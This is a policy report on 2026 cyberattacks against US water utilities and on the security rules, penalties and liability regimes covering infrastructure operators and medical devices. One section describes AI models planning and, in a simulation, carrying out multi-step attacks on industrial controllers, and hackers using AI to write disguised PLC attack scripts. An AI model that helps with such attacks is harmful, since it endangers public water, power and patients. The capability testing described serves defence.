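The largest campaign so far began on 26 July 2026, about five months into a war between the United States and Iran. In two days, hackers got into more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported attacks, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). (The EPA is the US Environmental Protection Agency.)

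The hackers connected to PLCs that were open to the internet. In the cases the FBI had seen, these were all older Rockwell Automation models. The hackers then changed the PLCs' addresses and passwords. Operators could no longer monitor the equipment, and in some cases could not control it. Some utilities reported a loss of pressure, and others reported flooding. The effect depended on whether a PLC controlled a pump or only monitored it, and on how quickly staff could switch to manual operation. At least one organisation found that the hackers had changed its PLC programs at several sites.

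Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, had one of the more serious outages. On Monday morning, a water operator found that a pump wasn't working. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that the hackers had shut down the controls for the well and the treatment plant, leaving the town with only the water in its tower. The town asked residents to use less water for a few hours. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that workers isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. McLaughlin instead says they took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours. The workers may have done both. Nobody lost their supply, because the tower usually holds enough for two days.

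Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage lift stations. Staff disconnected the PLCs from the mobile network and ran the equipment by hand. The Hacker News reports that South St. Paul and Maple Plain also kept their services going, although Maple Plain declared a local emergency. Minnesota's IT agency counted a system as "impacted" if investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, so the count of more than 30 can include towns that had no trouble with their water.

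National totals are also uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces a count by the think tank CSIS that adds up to 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota. CSIS rated one attack, in Georgia, as medium in severity and all the others lower. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) reports attacks in a dozen or more states. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* gives the highest total, but CISA was counting internet-exposed systems that hackers had targeted, rather than utilities. One utility may have several such systems, and some of them may have kept working.

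CISA (2026) said on 30 July that the attacks had led to boil-water notices. On the same day, Minnesota's IT agency said that no community in the state was asking residents to change how they used drinking water. Both statements can be true, because the agency was describing only requests still in force in Minnesota, and Braham's request had ended on Monday.

The clearest example of a boil-water notice comes from Clayton County, outside Atlanta. Its water authority serves more than 250,000 people, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Metro Atlanta water system hit by cyberattack possibly linked to Iran* (2026). A pump station there failed at about 1 a.m. on 27 July, and some customers had low pressure or no water until about 4 a.m. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, so the authority told people to boil their water as a precaution. It lifted the notice the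 next day, after tests showed the water was safe. WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies* reports that the authority did not say until the following Monday that hackers may have caused or contributed to the failure. This may be why early news reports didn't connect the notice with the attacks.

### Who was responsible

American intelligence agencies are confident that the IRGC was behind the campaign, according to two people who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The government had not formally attributed the campaign by 10 August, partly because officials still disagreed about which group within the IRGC had done it. President Trump rejected the idea and blamed Minnesota's government.

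CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* reports that CyberAv3ngers claimed responsibility, but McLaughlin wrote on 12 August that no known Iranian group had. A claim would be weak evidence, since CISA says the group has falsely claimed attacks before. Technical evidence is probably a better guide. In November, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that CyberAv3ngers had spent 18 months preparing to tamper with several brands of controller at American water utilities and elsewhere (ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises the findings). Those preparations are consistent with the July campaign but do not prove that the group carried it out.

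Small Wars Journal suggests that the hackers may have concentrated on Minnesota for political effect. Shared network designs could also explain the pattern. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside companies had set up similar networks for several victims. If one contractor used the same insecure design in 20 towns, a hacker who found the flaw in one town could repeat the attack in the others, just as one faulty backend exposes every car of a brand.

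Suing Iran is hardly practical for a resident with a flooded basement, so the utility is the obvious defendant. Buterin's rule would not have helped, because nothing catastrophic happened and no agency has publicly suggested that an AI ran the attacks. The utility may have no insurance for the claim if the conflict with Iran lets its insurer treat the attacks as acts of war.

### What AI adds

The July attacks required little skill, but AI is making harder attacks easier. In August 2026, five American agencies warned that hackers were using AI to write scripts for attacking Siemens controllers. The hackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools, according to NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). They used public information about flaws and looked for controllers that were open to the internet or poorly protected. The targets included factories,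 chemical plants, and energy and water companies. Some of the controller models are designed for safety systems like the one in Rabigh.

The agencies think the hackers were probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The agencies reported no destruction, but the hackers had both read data from controllers and written data to them, possibly to test what they could do. The agencies also said that AI dramatically reduces the time and expertise needed to develop such tools.

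Tests of AI models support this, although most measure only part of an attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test in which Frenos, a security company, gave 10 models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a particular goal. The models made 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time, while three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%.

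Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the low scores reflect a lack of ability or a refusal to help. It also sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in alarming results. The plans might fail in practice, since a real plant may differ from its documentation and its operators may notice the attack. But Frenos used a fairly simple set-up, and its co-founder Harry Thomas expects that better tools would have raised the scores. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a separate report that Anthropic's Claude could help hackers develop strategies against PLCs used by water utilities.

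The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can carry out an attack and not just plan it. An attack on its simulated industrial network, Cooling Tower, takes seven steps. In March 2026, the institute reported that the best models completed fewer than two of them on average. In May, it reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all seven in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. Developers have since released stronger models. The simulation had no defenders, which makes it easier to attack than a well-run chemical plant, but perhaps not much easier than a small utility where nobody monitors the network.

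These results matter most for attacks like Triton, which require knowledge of the plant. A model that can read the manuals and the stolen program files may supply much of that knowledge. Defenders can use AI too, and McLaughlin reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding work on AI agents that would protect water systems in real time. But utilities that still use factory passwords are unlikely to be among the first to install these agents.

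### What owners could have prevented

| Attack | Weakness that let the hackers in or helped them | Who could have fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Remote access with only a password | Owner |
| Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Key left in the "program" position; unknown flaw in the controllers | Owner for the key; manufacturer for the flaw |
| Aliquippa, 2023 | PLC open to the internet with a default password | Owner; manufacturer could have required a new password |
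| Poland, 2025 | Remote access with only a password; factory passwords | Owner or its contractor |
| US water systems, 2026 | PLCs open to the internet, often with weak passwords or none | Owner, if it knew about the connection; otherwise its contractor |

A utility can take a PLC off the open internet, whereas car owners cannot repair a gateway or households re-encrypt a robot. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, whose water system serves about 135,000 people, has refused for years to connect its controls to the outside world, which largely protected it in July. Gus Serino, a consultant and former water engineer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that fixing such systems takes little effort or expense and would remove most of the easy targets.

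Warnings alone have not been enough to get most exposed industrial controllers taken off the internet. Researchers at Georgia Tech found more than 7,000 PLCs open to the internet, in water plants, hospitals, airports and elsewhere, and told the owners. Only 30% were then taken offline, according to WABE. Most had been connected for convenience, so that staff could run the equipment from home. Liability is meant to influence decisions like this, because the owner gets the convenience while other people bear part of the risk.

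Some owners did not know they had a problem. CISA warned that even utilities with good security might have mobile modems that a supplier or contractor had installed without documenting them. Many small and medium-sized utilities leave the security settings to contractors, some of whom use default or weak passwords. Under a negligence rule, a court could ask whether the utility had ever requested a list of its outside connections. Under strict liability, the utility would have to pay the victim and then try to recover the money from the contractor. That gives the utility a reason to check the contractor's work, but it may be hard on a town with two water operators.

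Ageing equipment also complicates liability. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that industrial controllers can't be updated on demand. The manufacturer has to certify each fix, the plant may have to stop while staff install it, and sometimes no fix exists. Replacing a controller that no longer receives updates may cost more than a small town can spend in a year. It would be unfair to blame the owner for an unpatched flaw in such a device. But the FBI and EPA advise owners to isolate old equipment if they can't replace it, and isolation would have stopped strangers from reaching the PLCs in July, whether or not the PLCs had flaws. A court should therefore ask who could connect to the controller before asking which software version it ran.

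### Damages that customers pay themselves

A utility that can prevent a hijack still may not respond to liability as a company would. If a hijack injured someone and the damages were $5 million, the cost would be about $2,900 per resident in Braham and about $20 per resident in Clayton County. Minnesota law would reduce Braham's cost because it generally caps a town's liability at $500,000 per claimant and $1.5 million per incident, but hijack liability could not then cover a serious accident without an exception to the cap.

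The town's residents are also the people most likely to be hurt. If contaminated water made 100 of them ill, the others would compensate them through higher water bills or taxes. This is fair to the victims and spreads the loss. But it creates a weaker incentive to secure equipment than a claim against a company's profits, because the managers who left the PLC exposed lose very little. Compulsory security standards, with grants for the smallest utilities, would probably do more to improve security.

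A privately owned chemical plant is different because its neighbours bear much of the risk and its shareholders would pay. Under Germany's Environmental Liability Act, the operator of a listed installation is already strictly liable, up to €85 million, if it injures people through pollution, an explosion or similar effects. The only general exception is force majeure, which would probably be as hard to plead after a hack as it is for a car's keeper. English law is more lenient. Someone who keeps a dangerous substance on their land is strictly liable if it escapes and damages a neighbour's property, but courts have long made an exception when a stranger caused the escape. In *Box v Jubb* (1879), the owners of a reservoir did not have to pay for a flood because somebody else had emptied another reservoir into the stream that fed it. A hacker who opened a valve would probably count as a stranger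 too, so the neighbours would have to prove that the plant's owner had been careless. Hijack liability would therefore add little in Germany below the cap. In England, it would remove the stranger defence, which could otherwise protect a chemical company that had left its safety controllers open to the internet if its neighbours could not prove how the hacker got in.

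## Security duties and penalties for infrastructure operators

Most of the weaknesses that let hackers into water plants and power companies were simple enough to forbid in advance, such as factory passwords and remote access without a second login check. North America, the European Union and Britain have such rules for some operators. Regulators can fine violators before anyone is hurt, but the money doesn't go to victims. How much owner liability would add depends on how well these rules work and what currently stops victims from suing.

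### Grid standards and the Duke Energy settlement

The most detailed rules cover electricity. After a blackout in August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress made reliability standards for the grid compulsory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. The security standards are called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards.

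An operator first sorts its computer systems into high, medium and low tiers by how badly their loss or misuse could affect the grid. The largest control centres are high tier, systems that could quickly disrupt 1,500 megawatts of generation at one plant are medium tier, and most others are low tier. In the upper two tiers, staff who log in from outside generally need a second check as well as a password. The operator must also review new security patches at least every 35 days and either install them or plan another way to reduce the risk. That alternative is useful for industrial controllers, which are hard to update. Low-tier systems need only basic protections.

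The Ukrainian electricity companies lacked a second login check in 2015. But they were distribution companies, and Congress left local distribution out of the federal standards, so an American company in the same position might answer only to its state regulator.

Regional bodies audit the operators, the most important ones at least every three years. The maximum fine is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*, but actual penalties are much lower. In January 2019, NERC announced a $10 million settlement over 127 violations, many of them long-lasting. It did not name the company, but journalists soon reported that it was Duke Energy, one of the largest American utilities. The settlement averaged about $79,000 per violation, whereas the fine for a single violation at today's maximum would pass $10 million in a week. Duke's revenue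 in 2018 was about $24.5 billion, so the penalty equalled less than four hours' revenue. Duke also had to reorganise its security programme, which may have cost more than the fine.

Other penalties have been even smaller. RTO Insider's *FERC Approves $450,000 Penalty in ReliabilityFirst* reports one against another unnamed company. In 2020, FERC and NERC stopped publishing details of security violations because hackers might use them. The precaution is reasonable, but a careless company's customers and investors may never hear about its fine as a result.

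Some public bodies don't have to pay fines. The Southwestern Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity from dams, challenged a $19,500 penalty for breaking the security standards. A federal appeals court cancelled the penalty in 2014 because Congress had not clearly authorized fines against federal agencies.

### Pipeline directives

American pipelines had only voluntary security guidelines until May 2021, when criminals broke into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier to the East Coast. They used an old remote-access account that needed only a password. They are not known to have reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and many petrol stations ran out of fuel.

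The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) responded with emergency directives for about 100 of the most critical operators. These operators must report incidents, separate their control systems from their office networks, restrict access and monitor for intruders. The TSA approves each operator's plan, and the operator must regularly test whether the measures work. The first detailed directive prescribed specific measures, which operators said suited office computers better than industrial ones. In 2022 the TSA switched to setting goals and letting operators choose how to meet them.

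These directives expire after about a year unless the TSA renews them, which makes it harder for operators to plan long-term investments. The TSA proposed a permanent rule in November 2024, more than three years after the first directive.

Officials said in 2021 that fines would start at around $7,000 a day. The federal pipeline safety agency proposed the largest penalty against Colonial, nearly $1 million, partly because the company had not planned properly for running the pipeline by hand. Manual operation also kept the Ukrainian blackouts short, so it was sensible to penalise poor planning for it.

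### NIS2 and the British bill

The EU's NIS2 directive covers far more kinds of organisation, including energy, water, transport and health services. It generally applies to those with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. They must manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours. National authorities can inspect the most important organisations at any time, but usually examine the others only after evidence of a problem. Each country's maximum fine for the most important organisations must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

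NIS2 also makes managers responsible. They must approve and oversee the security measures and take training. If a company in the "essential" category ignores repeated orders, a regulator can seek to have its chief executive temporarily suspended. This power does not cover public administration.

A directive binds a country's companies only once that country has turned it into national law. The deadline was October 2024, but only six of the 27 EU countries had finished by January 2025, according to The Record. In July 2026, the European Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court and asked for financial penalties. Ireland could owe €2.8m plus daily fines, which taxpayers would have to cover (The Irish Times, *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines*, 2026).

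The Dutch law took effect on 15 August 2026 and covers around 8,000 organisations (Telecompaper, *NIS2, CER laws to take effect in Netherlands from 15 August*). More than half of them had not registered when registration became mandatory (Monterie, 2026, *Helft NIS2-organisaties mist deadline*). France's National Assembly adopted its bill in November, which covers more than 18,000 companies and public bodies (Olivier, 2026, *Cyberattaques à répétition*).

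Britain has had similar rules since 2018. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* explains that operators of essential services must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and that twelve regulators supervise them. The rules apply only to large operators. A water supplier, for example, normally has to serve at least 200,000 people.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the rules to data centres, companies that control large electrical loads, and medium and large managed service providers, which run other organisations' computers. These providers resemble the contractors that had set up several of the American water networks hacked in July 2026. They would also have to notify customers probably affected by an incident, which could help owners who would not otherwise notice a hijack. In October the government tabled an amendment that would help it learn how security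 incidents involving AI occur (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

The bill is not yet law. The House of Lords is due to consider it again on 7 December (Business Quarter, 2026, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*). Even after it passes, most of the new duties will need further regulations before they take effect. A Lords committee said in November that the bill falls short of the security standards Britain needs, and that regulators must have enough staff and money to enforce them (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

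| Rules | Main duties | Who checks | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP, upper tiers | Second login check, regular patch reviews and other detailed measures | Regional bodies, by audit | Up to $1,584,648 per violation per day |
| US pipeline directives | Separate networks, access limits, monitoring, approved plan | TSA | From about $7,000 a day in 2021 |
| EU NIS2, most important organisations | Risk management, incident reports, trained managers | National authorities | Maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover |
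| UK, current rules | "Appropriate and proportionate" measures, incident reports | Twelve regulators | Up to £17 million |
| UK bill | The same for more organisations, with faster reports | Twelve regulators | Up to £17 million or 4% of turnover |

### The gap in American water regulation

American water utilities have much lighter duties than grid companies. Under America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, a water system that serves more than 3,300 people must assess its risks, including those to its computers, prepare an emergency plan, and certify to the EPA that it has done both. It must repeat this every five years. The Act does not require the utility to fix the weaknesses it finds. Braham, the Minnesota town of 1,700 that lost control of its well and treatment plant in July, is too small for these requirements to apply.

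In March 2023, the EPA tried to fill the gap without a new law by telling states to check computer security during their existing sanitary inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and water industry groups joined them in arguing that the EPA was creating new duties without following rulemaking procedure. A federal appeals court put the policy on hold in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. The EPA can still order a utility to correct a serious security flaw in an emergency, according to CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026).

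The July 2026 cyberattacks on water utilities revived the argument over regulation. On 10 August, Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act, which would let the EPA require utilities to fix weaknesses it identifies and would make security evaluations compulsory for large utilities. Willson (2026), in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, calls the bill a second attempt at the 2023 approach. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for water, called the attacks frightening but said utilities needed more resources.

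Both sides have a point, because a town cannot follow a rule that nobody on its staff understands. CyberScoop reports that about 45,000 water systems each serve 3,300 people or fewer. Auditing each of them every three years would take 15,000 audits a year. The bill would also provide $600 million a year, or about $12,000 for each of the country's roughly 50,000 small, medium and large water systems. That could pay a contractor to find every outside connection and close the unnecessary ones, though it would not cover a security engineer's salary.

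Government has been quicker to offer help than to make rules. On 31 August, the White House and Texas launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in which 13 companies offer free security services to the state's water utilities (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*). The White House may extend it to other states. The pilot could fix simple problems quickly, but a small utility may struggle to keep using the tools once it has to pay for them.

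### Security or paperwork

It is hard to show that compulsory standards reduce hijacks. Successful attacks on physical equipment are rare, regulators keep many details secret, and a new duty to report incidents makes attacks look more common. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to September 2025, more than twice as many as the year before. That rise is weak evidence about the rules, because most British organisations are outside them and hackers were probably more active.

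The UK government has reviewed its own rules twice, finding in 2020 that they were raising security standards, but unevenly across sectors, and in 2022 that they were vital but needed updating. These findings are mildly encouraging, but better security practice is only indirect evidence of fewer successful attacks. Iranian hackers reportedly shut down a British power plant for several days in July 2026 (Coker, 2026, *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas*). Nobody has named the plant, and British rules generally cover only generators with at least 2,000 megawatts of capacity, so it may have been exempt.

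Evidence from the United States supports standards slightly more. The July campaign disrupted water utilities, which have no detailed security standards, but not the large grid companies, which do. However, grid companies also have bigger budgets and more staff, and the hackers may have preferred to target water utilities.

A utility can comply with the 2018 water act by recording that its controller has a factory password, without changing it. Even so, the EPA reported in May 2024 that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating the act's basic requirements. Its inspectors also found factory passwords still in use.

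By contrast, the NERC standards give companies a reason to redesign their systems. If a company splits a large power plant's controls so that no shared system can affect 1,500 megawatts, the plant can avoid the medium tier. A hijacker who breaks into one part can then stop fewer generators, even if the company made the change only to avoid paperwork.

A short rule barring controllers from accepting connections from the open internet would therefore probably help small utilities more than another compulsory assessment. Inspectors can check compliance remotely by scanning for exposed devices, as the Georgia Tech researchers did, and a regulator could fine owners who ignore a warning.

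### Why victims receive nothing from a fine

A fine punishes the breach of a rule, and the amount usually depends on how serious the breach was and how the company behaved. Suppose two utilities leave identical controllers open to the internet. A hijacker finds one controller but not the other, and uses it to burst a water main, injuring ten people. A regulator could fine both utilities the same amount. Under a damages rule, only the hijacked utility would owe money, which would go to the ten victims for their injuries.

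Fining both utilities makes sense as a deterrent because they took the same risk. It also works when the harm would be more than any company could pay for afterwards. But the regulator has to discover the breach, and the government keeps the money. The ten victims would still need to sue, and infrastructure operators have unusually strong legal protection against such claims.

One source of protection is the tariff, the document that sets a utility's prices and terms of service. Once a state regulator approves it, the tariff binds customers whether or not they have read it. Many tariffs exclude or limit liability for service interruptions. Regulators accept this because a utility that had to compensate every business for interruptions would charge all its customers more.

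The leading New York case is *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981), which arose from the blackout of July 1977. Consolidated Edison's tariff protected it from claims for ordinary negligence, but not for gross negligence, meaning a failure to take even slight care. A grocery chain won because the jury found the company grossly negligent. If a hijacker caused a similar blackout today, a utility would almost certainly not be grossly negligent for having an unknown software flaw, but it might be for leaving a control system open to the internet with a factory password.

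Some victims can't recover damages even when a utility was grossly negligent. Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, fell on the unlit stairs of his apartment building during the same blackout. He was a Consolidated Edison customer, but his landlord had the contract for lighting the stairs. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court rejected his claim against Consolidated Edison because the court feared exposing a utility to unlimited liability to millions of people.

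Public bodies have a separate defence for decisions that involve official discretion. The leading federal case, *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), arose after fertiliser from a government programme exploded in the port of Texas City in 1947, killing more than 500 people. The Supreme Court held that the victims could not sue the government because its decisions about the programme involved such discretion. Congress later paid compensation under a special law. Courts have since narrowed the defence, but it still covers decisions that balance safety against cost and other policy aims.

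Minnesota gives its towns similar protection. If Braham's council considered hiring a security contractor but spent the money on new pipes instead, the town might be immune, but it probably wouldn't be if an employee forgot to change a default password. A town may be safer from lawsuits if it considered the risk and rejected the precaution than if it never thought about security.

Making utilities liable for hijacked equipment would change little unless the legislature also overrode the liability limits in their tariffs and the immunity of publicly owned utilities. The legislature could limit the override to deaths and injuries, leaving utilities protected against claims for spoiled food and lost sales, which could be far more numerous after a blackout.

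### Hijack liability in a town of 1,700

Suppose Braham's chance of a hijack that injures ten people is 1 in 100 a year, and each victim's losses are $500,000. The expected harm is $50,000 a year. A contractor who charges $10,000 a year, or about $6 per resident, could halve the risk. The service is worth buying because it would prevent $25,000 of expected harm a year.

If the town were strictly liable but kept Minnesota's cap of $1.5 million per incident, the service would reduce the town's expected payment by only $7,500, so the town would save money by not buying it. After a hijack, each victim would get $150,000, less than a third of their losses.

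Without the cap, buying the service would save the town money on average. But the residents would pay any award themselves, which weakens the council's incentive. A large fine would have the same drawback, and the money would leave the town instead of going to its injured residents.

A $12,000 grant would pay for the contractor, and a rule could require the town to spend it on that. This seems clearly better than hijack liability at preventing the injuries, although the victims would still need compensation if prevention failed. If the contractor had left the controller exposed, the victims should be able to sue the contractor too, since it can spread the cost of better security over many customers and the town can't.

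### Whether only large losses move boards

The case for damages is much stronger for large investor-owned companies. Their boards compare the cost of security with the likely cost of going without it, and fines are often too small to affect the comparison. In *Enforcement* (2025), the UK government admits that, for many larger operators, the current maximum fine of £17 million can be less than the cost of complying. A board would find it harder to ignore damages for a destroyed neighbourhood.

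Under a similar rule, California courts make electricity companies pay for property damage from fires that their equipment starts, even if the companies were not negligent. After fires in 2017 and 2018, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) faced more than $30 billion in potential liabilities. This had a much greater effect on the company than any security fine has had on a utility. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, replaced its chief executive and most of its board, and has since spent billions of dollars on burying power lines and other fire prevention.

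But PG&E had been subject to the rule for years before the fires, and the prospect of such losses had not made it safe enough. The losses then exceeded what it could pay. A $13.5 billion settlement gave victims half of their compensation in company shares, and the trust that handles their claims could not pay them in full. Customers have paid for much of the later work through higher bills. Regulators and a criminal court were also pressing the company to change, so its improvements were not due to liability alone.

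PG&E's board could learn from earlier wildfire losses, but a chemical company's board may never have seen a hijack that hurt anyone. The personal duties in NIS2 apply even without such experience, so a chief executive who ignores a regulator's orders can face suspension even if no one ever hijacks the plant.

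## Medical devices: security checks before sale

Rules such as NIS2 apply to companies that already run the equipment. In the United States, a manufacturer must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new connected medical device is secure before selling it. A hijacked insulin pump could kill the person wearing it, but nobody proposes holding the patient liable. Buterin's phrase "owners or operators" would, if read literally, include someone who owns a pacemaker, even though that person is the most likely victim and cannot change the software.

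### What section 524B requires

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. The section, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, covers medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA can exempt categories of devices.

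The FDA interprets "can connect" broadly. Its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), includes devices with Bluetooth and even those with only a USB port for servicing, whether or not the manufacturer meant them to go online. This is sensible because the manufacturer doesn't control what a hospital plugs in.

A manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them. The manufacturer must also have design and maintenance processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. The FDA counts update servers among those systems.

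The manufacturer must fix ordinary known flaws on a regular cycle, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. The FDA lets the regular cycle vary with the danger, so a connected thermometer may need less frequent updates than a surgical robot, although a hijacker might use the thermometer to reach other devices. For uncontrolled risks, FDA guidance from 2016 recommends that the manufacturer tell users within 30 days of learning of the flaw and distribute a fix within 60. Nissan Leaf owners heard about the flaws in their cars after about 20 months.

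The last item is a list of the device's software components, including those from other companies. If someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, these lists show which devices contain it. The law requires manufacturers to give the list to the FDA. It doesn't require them to give it to users, but the guidance recommends that they do.

The guidance also advises against default passwords, and against designs in which breaking into one device reveals the keys to others. Unitree's robots, which all shared one Bluetooth key, would not have met the second recommendation. But the guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer can satisfy the law in other ways. The FDA added a chapter on section 524B in June 2025 and reissued the document on 3 February 2026. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the reissue as a minor update to match new rules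 on manufacturers' quality systems.

### Refusals and delays

Security became part of the FDA's "refuse to accept" checklist on 1 October 2023, as Won and Shapiro (2023) had explained that April in *It's the Law Now*. The FDA can therefore turn away an incomplete application before reviewing it, and it can also reject a device after review. The guidance gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption to resist a newly discovered threat. If the manufacturer can't show that the alarms would still be accurate, the FDA would probably refuse clearance.

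There is little public data on how often this happens. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, the health department's inspector general found before section 524B that the FDA had almost always accepted the security of networked devices, because manufacturers could supply whatever was missing.

More recent figures come from *Top FDA Cybersecurity Deficiencies* (2026), by Blue Goat Cyber, a company that sells help with applications. It analyses more than 30 letters in which the FDA asked for further security information. In about 90% of them, the FDA raised problems with the component list, usually missing support dates or the wrong file format. This doesn't show how common such problems are among all applications, because the sample contains only those the FDA had already questioned.

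A deficiency letter pauses the FDA's review and gives the manufacturer 180 days to respond. Blue Goat Cyber's *12 Reasons the FDA Rejects Medical Device Cybersecurity Submissions* estimates that each letter adds 8 to 12 weeks. The company also advertises more than 250 cleared applications and no rejections. It has reasons to exaggerate the delays and its own success, but its figures suggest that the FDA mostly delays insecure devices instead of rejecting them.

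A ten-week delay would still cost a manufacturer almost $10 million in sales on a device expected to sell $50 million a year. The manufacturer bears that cost even if no hijacker ever attacks the device, so it has a reason to improve security that doesn't depend on a future lawsuit. But a badly formatted list may also make patients wait for a better treatment.

### Pacemakers, patient monitors and DNA sequencers

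In August 2017, the FDA announced a recall of Abbott pacemakers, about 465,000 of them in American patients. Researchers had found a way around the pacemakers' check on incoming radio commands. A skilled attacker nearby could have changed a pacemaker's settings, or drained its battery by repeatedly waking its radio, according to CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017). The American Hospital Association (2017) reported no known harm to patients.

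The recall required a software update, not surgery, and a clinician could install it in person in about three minutes. But a failed update could stop the pacemaker working. Based on the manufacturer's earlier updates, the FDA put the chance of a complete loss of function at 0.003%. At that rate, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would have disabled about 14. CISA therefore advised doctors to weigh the risk of updating against the risk of an attack and, for patients who depended on their pacemaker, to consider doing the update where a temporary replacement was at hand.

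*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. Some of the other 75% may have decided with their doctor that the update wasn't worth the risk, so a court would be wrong to treat every skipped update as negligence.

In January 2025, the FDA warned that an outsider could take control of Contec CMS8000 monitors, which display patients' heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs. If a monitor showed normal readings for a patient whose heart was failing, nurses might come too late. The monitors also sent patient data outside the hospital once they were online. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* found the hidden access in all three software versions it examined. The security company Claroty thought bad design was a more likely explanation than a deliberate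 backdoor, because the manual listed the internet address involved, but the monitors were unsafe to connect either way.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) warned that an attacker could exploit every affected monitor on a network at the same time. The FDA knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths. It told hospitals to disconnect the monitors from their networks, and to stop using any that relied on remote monitoring. In July, Contec released a patch that makes the monitors safer by removing their networking altogether. A hospital that installs it can no longer use the monitors to watch several patients from one desk, even if it bought them for that purpose.

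Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million over alleged security failings in machines it had sold to federal agencies. A former manager had sued on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that obtain federal money by deception. The manager received $1.9 million of the settlement (Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*). The complaint alleged that Illumina had written login details directly into its software and given ordinary users too much access.

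The government's announcement mentions no hijack or injured patient. The government argued that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken in, according to *DOJ Settlement With Medical Technology Company Signals Expanding Cybersecurity FCA Risk* (Dunn, Florence and colleagues, 2025). The settlement did not determine liability. *Biotech contractor settles for $9.8 million with DOJ over alleged cybersecurity lapses*, in The Record, reports that Illumina denied the allegations and said it had fixed the software problems between 2022 and 2024.

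This kind of lawsuit seems useful for other equipment. An employee who knows that a robot's security is poor can sue before anyone hijacks it, and the reward offsets some of the risk to their career. But the Act protects government money, so it would not apply to a robot maker that sold only to families.

As is typical, nobody is known to have been hurt in these cases. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) counts 18 FDA security alerts between 2013 and January 2025, with no reported injuries or deaths. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page, the agency knows of no deliberate attack on a device in clinical use in any of these cases. The record is reassuring but incomplete, because doctors might mistake a hijacked pump's overdose for a nurse's error. Because there are no known deaths, nobody can show that section 524B has saved lives by comparing death counts before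 and after 2023.

### When approval bars a lawsuit

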